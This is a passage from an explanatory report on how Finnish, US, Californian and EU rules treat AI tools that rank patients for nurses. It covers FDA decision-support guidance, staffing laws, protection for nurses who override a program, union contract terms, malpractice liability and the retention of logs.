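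SuPer, a union for practical nurses, objected. Its chair, Päivi Inberg, said that AI can't see a patient's expressions and gestures or hear their tone of voice, and that it takes no responsibility for its decisions. She also complained that practical nurses used to make these assessments in primary care, until the law was changed under the previous government. According to Demokraatti's *Super* (2026), the union wants the government to return the task to practical nurses instead of giving it to a machine.

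Inberg has a fair point about consistency. If the state thinks the task needs more training than a practical nurse has, it should explain why a program may do it. The government might answer that a program would only collect symptoms before a professional decided, or that it had done better than practical nurses in tests. Both newspapers have ties to opposition parties, and both report the union's side without the government's reasons or a timetable. Inberg says practical nurses did the work safely, but the reports give no figures for the nurses' errors.

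The details of any future law would matter more than the general permission. If a professional has to confirm each assessment, the system stays at about level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the program can turn patients away by itself, the law would have to meet the GDPR's conditions for automated decisions based on health data, and the AI Act's duties would probably apply later.

### American rules on software that advises clinicians

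In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), which is final but non-binding guidance, explains which programs count as devices. A program that advises clinicians isn't a device if it meets four criteria.

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
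2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

Registered nurses count as professionals here. The FDA recommends that suppliers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the program, and by having the program show any missing or unexpected data. On the invented ward, the screen might show that the program has no information on how the man in bed 12 looks, which would at least remind the nurse to look at him.

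A program for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if it gives clear reasons, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review them. According to the guidance, automation bias is stronger when people have to act quickly. For example, the FDA may not actively regulate a program that estimates someone's general risk of a future heart problem, but a program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours is a device.

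The FDA also considers software a device if it detects sepsis and raises an alarm, uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration, or advises whether to move a stroke patient to a specialist centre. A care robot's list resembles this software when it sends the nurse to a patient because he is getting worse. A list that only put washes and walks in order would be easier to keep outside the device rules.

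The boundary isn't clear, because the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency left the same question open in the 2022 version of the guidance. In the four-bed example, a single list ranks both the fall that is seconds away and the antibiotic that is already seventy minutes late.

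If the program is a device, its supplier may need the FDA's permission before selling it. The guidance covers products, so it doesn't address how much time the nurse has or who on the ward can change the list. The FDA probably couldn't regulate a roster program, since federal law doesn't count software for a hospital's administrative support as a device.

### The federal rule on discrimination

A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services forbids health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, even a paper chart. The department explains that this includes tools for allocating resources to patients, but not tools for staffing or scheduling appointments, so the rule would cover a ranking of patients but not a nurses' roster.

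Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The triage aid that Levin and colleagues describe uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to examine how those inputs affect its recommendations.

This search would have missed the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, because the algorithm didn't use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool.

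### Nurses and numbers in California

California's hospital regulations address who decides more directly than the AI Act or the FDA's guidance. An emergency department must have a registered nurse available to triage patients when they arrive, and the hospital can't count her towards its minimum staffing while she is triaging. She may use a program's advice, but the hospital can't replace her with one.

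The state also sets minimum staffing by type of unit. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department and five on a general medical or surgical ward. The night nurse's four patients would be within the ward limit, but the ten she has during a surge would be double it. Because these limits are fixed, a program can't raise them by rating patients as less ill.

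Above the minimum, hospitals must add staff according to a patient classification system, which estimates how much nursing each patient needs. Acuity software can make these estimates, but the system must reflect a registered nurse's assessment of the patients. A committee must review the system's accuracy at least once a year, and at least half the members must be registered nurses who give direct care. If the review finds that the system needs changes, the hospital has thirty days to make them.

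This gives nurses some of what Weston calls control over practice. They help judge whether the system measures patients' needs correctly, which is more than an opinion survey offers. But the nursing administrator appoints the committee's members, and the committee reviews how much nursing patients need rather than whom a nurse should visit first. A hospital could have a similar committee test a ranking program's weights each year on cases like the four beds.

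### Legal protection for an override

A nurse who overrides a program already has some legal support. Under California's professional standards, registered nurses are expected to advocate for their patients, which includes trying to change decisions that go against a patient's interests. State law also forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. If Adam Hart had worked in California, neither rule would have let him cancel the fluids himself, but the second might have helped him if his manager had punished him for complaining.

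Some newer laws reserve particular decisions for licensed professionals. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan AI drafts. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed professional decide whether to refuse or delay care as medically unnecessary. Neither law was written to address which patient a nurse sees first.

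Laws that protect workers from software their managers use are harder to pass. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it that October. The bill covered workers in general, and it would still have let a manager lower a nurse's score after reading the program's report. The dispute over triage at Kaiser has kept attention on the subject, and Romeo describes workers and policymakers in August 2026 as still seeking safeguards through legislation and collective bargaining.

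A law that properly protected nurses who override the program would have to cover small penalties, such as a lower performance score, as well as dismissal. It would also need to exclude nurses who reject every recommendation without looking at their patients.

### What nurses can bargain for

Nurses can ask for such protection in a contract without waiting for a law. During the New York nurses' strike in the winter of 2026, some picketers at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital carried signs such as "Ask for a real nurse", according to Mills Rodrigo. He reports these demands but no AI terms from the contracts. National Nurses United, the New York union's parent, would rather have more nurses than better software and is campaigning for federal limits on the number of patients per nurse.

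The most useful contract terms would be specific. A promise to "consult nurses about AI" might produce one meeting after the hospital had bought the program. A clause giving bedside nurses votes on the weights in the priority rule would give them some control over it. A ban on using override counts in performance reviews would protect individual nurses' decisions to override the program. If the hospital broke either clause, the union could usually take the complaint to an outside arbitrator.

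A contract can also deal with local problems that no legislature would think of, such as which errands a robot may choose for itself on the night shift. But it protects only the staff it covers, and only until it expires. It doesn't bind the supplier either, so the hospital would need a purchase agreement that lets it change the weights. Patients aren't a party to the nurses' contract, and they might want a different rule.

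### Malpractice when a nurse follows or rejects the list

None of these rules determines who pays when patients are seen in the wrong order. In a negligence case, an American court generally asks whether the nurse did what a reasonably careful nurse would have done in the same situation. That is hard to judge when the nurse used a ranking program, because the profession has had little time to develop a shared practice for using them.

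If the nurse follows the list and the man in bed 12 collapses, his lawyer can argue that a careful nurse would have trusted her own eyes. But the man in bed 3 could also sue if he gets worse while she is at bed 12, on the grounds that she should have followed a tested program. What counts as careful may also change as more wards use such lists. While few do, a nurse who ignores the list is acting as most nurses do, but if nearly every ward relied on one, she might have to explain why she hadn't.

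Hospital policy could affect who is held responsible. If the hospital told nurses to treat the robot's list as advice, a nurse would find it harder to blame the list. If it told them to follow the list, a court might hold the hospital itself responsible. A policy that tells nurses to follow the list but always use their own judgement would not help a nurse decide which patient to see first or help a court decide who was at fault.

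Oversight rules may unintentionally help suppliers avoid liability. To stay outside the FDA's device rules, a company has to design its program so that clinicians don't rely mainly on it. After an accident, the company can point to that design and argue that the nurse should have decided for herself. A European supplier could make a similar argument from the override that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance stops a court from accepting these arguments, even if the nurse had twenty seconds to decide and was holding another patient.

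Full FDA approval could make it harder to sue the supplier. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this approval, which requires the agency's strictest review, blocks many state-law claims over a device. Most medical software reaches the market by easier routes, which generally give suppliers less protection from claims.

A new EU product liability directive should make it easier to sue the supplier. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Patients in the EU may then have less reason to sue over the nurse's conduct instead. Lawton and colleagues expect patients to do that in England, where the directive doesn't apply. A companion proposal would have eased claims based on someone's fault in using AI, but the European Commission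 withdrew it in 2025.

The outcome of a lawsuit may depend heavily on which records survive. Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Patients in many countries have longer than that to sue, and in England they normally have three years. A hospital that kept the logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the robot's list by the time a case began. If the nurse wrote "bed 12 grey and quiet, seen first" at the time, her note might be the only evidence of why she chose that order.
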